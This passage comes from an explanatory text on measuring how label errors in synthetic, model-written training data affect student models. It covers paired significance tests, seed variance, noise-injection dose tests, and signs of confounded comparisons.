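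Student models do inherit errors in this way. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a small model learned to find names in text from labels written by a language model. Of the names it missed in the test set, 78.9% were in places where the language model had also made an error. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) added human annotators' errors to both the training and test labels. As the errors increased, the measured score seemed to rise while the true score fell.

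Even established human-labelled tests need checking. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found label errors in 6% to 21% of the examples in existing datasets. Model-written tests have a further bias. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), every model ranked its own translations first when it both wrote the test and graded it. A student model that imitates the test's author might benefit from the same bias.

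### How large a gap must be

The standard error of a test score measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of questions. For accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 1.8 points at 80% accuracy on 500 questions. For two such runs treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 2.5 points. A 3-point gap then has a 95% interval from about −2 to +8 points, which includes zero, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

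Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Questions that both students get right, or both get wrong, then add almost nothing to the uncertainty. Suppose the student trained on the full set gets 400 of 500 right and the one trained on the repaired set gets 415. They differ on 45 questions, of which the second student wins 30 and the first wins 15. The standard error of the difference is:

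√(30 + 15 − (30 − 15)²/500) / 500 = 1.3 points

The interval is now 0.4 to 5.6 points, which excludes zero. If the students had differed on 105 questions, split 60 to 45, the gap would still be 3 points, but the interval would be −1 to +7. A paired test therefore helps most when the students get mostly the same questions right and wrong.

Miller also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about 7.84 × V/δ² questions, where V is the variance of the score differences. When each answer is marked right or wrong, V is close to the share of questions that only one student gets right. If that share is 10%, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 870 questions, and a 500-question test can reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more.

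Averaging over several sampled answers to each question also helps, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this variation is usually larger than the variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired difference between two models at 50% accuracy must be about 11 points to be significant. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to about 8 points, and using both reduces it to 2–4 points.

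Other features of a test can make the usual error bars too narrow. Miller found that the correct standard error could be three times the simple one when many questions concern the same passage. If a model grades the answers, its errors and the wording of its instructions add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in the applications it studied.

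Four students also make six pairs to compare. If the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be about 26%. The developer should therefore choose the main comparison in advance, or begin with a joint test of all the students, such as the one in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026).

### Repeating the training

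A paired test can show that two trained students differ, but the difference may come from the random seed used in training rather than from their datasets. The seed sets the order of the examples and some of the starting values. In Khan and Misri's experiment, students trained on identical data with different seeds gave different answers to 9.5% of the test items, although their total scores were almost equal.

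Scores can also vary widely between training runs that differ only in the random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or training method. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both seed counts are rough, because they rest on the variation among only three runs. In the low-scoring run, 41% of the answers lacked the required final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so much of the drop may have been a formatting failure.

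Most experiments need fewer seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1 point, the same formula gives three runs per dataset for detecting a 3-point effect. But some tests can't reach significance with so few runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that an exact Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the runs, can't give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs in each group. With four in each group, the minimum is 0.03.

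A non-significant result doesn't show that the errors are harmless. The developer should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then check whether the interval excludes any larger loss. The interval for Khan and Misri's run with 10% random errors included losses of up to 1.7 points. This result would satisfy a developer who can accept a 2-point loss, but not one whose limit is 1 point.

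### Adding known errors

A dose test estimates harm with less work because it doesn't require finding the existing errors. The developer corrupts labels at several rates, such as 10%, 20% and 40%, and trains a student at each rate. Khan and Misri kept the test labels clean. They gave each training example a random number between 0 and 1 and corrupted its label if the number was below the chosen rate. Every label corrupted at 10% was therefore also corrupted at 20%, which removes one source of random variation.

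Suppose an audit estimates that 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong. Corrupting a random 11% of all labels raises the noise rate to about 20%, since some of the corrupted labels were already wrong. If the model's score then falls by 1 point, the original errors may also have lowered it by about 1 point. If the score stays the same even at 40% noise, the test may be unable to detect harm. The heavily corrupted run therefore serves as a positive control, the term *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses for a case where the experiment should find an effect. That paper also uses a null test, in which nothing differs. Here, that could be two runs on the same data with different seeds.

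The main weakness of a dose test is that invented errors may be less harmful than natural ones. One example in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* pairs a passage stating that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1889 with the invented answer "the 10th century", a mistake few teacher models would make. When Chong and colleagues corrupted up to 20% of the part-of-speech labels in tweets, random errors hardly affected true performance, but errors from human annotators, which followed patterns in the text, lowered it steadily.

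Chong and colleagues took realistic errors from annotators' labels that later reviewers had overruled. For synthetic data, the equivalent would be wrong answers that the teacher gave in other attempts at the same question. A developer who has a repaired set can do even better by putting the original errors back in stages, for example a quarter at a time. The dose test then runs from the repaired set to the full set and uses only natural errors.

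### Harm that a correctness check misses

Training data can harm a model even when its answers are correct. In *Unveiling the Flaws*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) continued the original training of a 2-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens, of which 2% were question-answer pairs written by GPT-4. Its average score on six tests of knowledge, code and maths rose from 25.5 to 32.7. But after both versions had received the same chat training, the one trained on synthetic data was worse at following instructions. On FollowBench, 24.0% of its responses met every requirement, compared with 27.6% for the other version.

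Chen and colleagues attribute this to the uniform format of the pairs, in which words such as "question" and "answer" kept recurring. They found a similar drop, from 27.3% to 25.1%, with a different set of synthetic maths solutions. However, the comparison model had received no extra training before the chat stage, so the synthetic pairs were not the only difference. Some evidence does point to the pairs, since the affected model's score partly recovered, to 25.2%, when it trained on another 300 billion tokens of ordinary text. But no run tested the explanation directly by presenting the same content in more varied formats.

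In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), fine-tuning on maths traces improved reasoning but weakened instruction following, even though the researchers had kept only traces with correct answers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that its synthetic answers kept reusing templates. For example, answers to questions that asked only for a dead person's age also gave the birth and death dates. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that the way training examples represent missing reasoning can determine whether a model keeps writing out its reasoning, and that scores based only on answers can fail to show that it has stopped.

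In *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025), synthetic questions about a product helped more consistently than questions written by people, which were more varied. Uniform data may help a model trained for a narrow task, even if it would harm a general assistant.

Developers should also test whether student models follow instructions, and count the answers that a grading program can't read, because formatting problems can look like lost ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a 3-point drop in commonsense reasoning in all 12 of their fine-tuned models, but it became a 1.7-point gain when they asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format.

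### Signs of a confounded comparison

Researchers sometimes point out such problems in their own work. *A Real-Calibrated Synthetic-First Data Engine* (2026), which concerns image data, acknowledges that it trained each model once, that the models with synthetic data saw more images and received more updates, and that its raw and filtered sets came from separate generation runs. Readers of other papers should look for these signs:

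- The filtered set is smaller than the unfiltered one, and there is no random subset of the same size.
- One student trained on more tokens or received more updates.
- The two datasets have different teachers, prompts or source questions.
- The filter depends on how often a model solves each question, but the paper doesn't compare the difficulty of the questions before and after filtering.
- A gap of a few points comes from one training run per dataset, with no paired test.
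- The researchers chose the best version of each student by its score on the test set.
- The teacher also wrote, labelled or graded the test.
- The gain appears mainly on tests that resemble the training format. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), rewriting web text as tables raised the score on a reading test by 18.7 points but lowered it on a commonsense test from 9.3 to 7.7.
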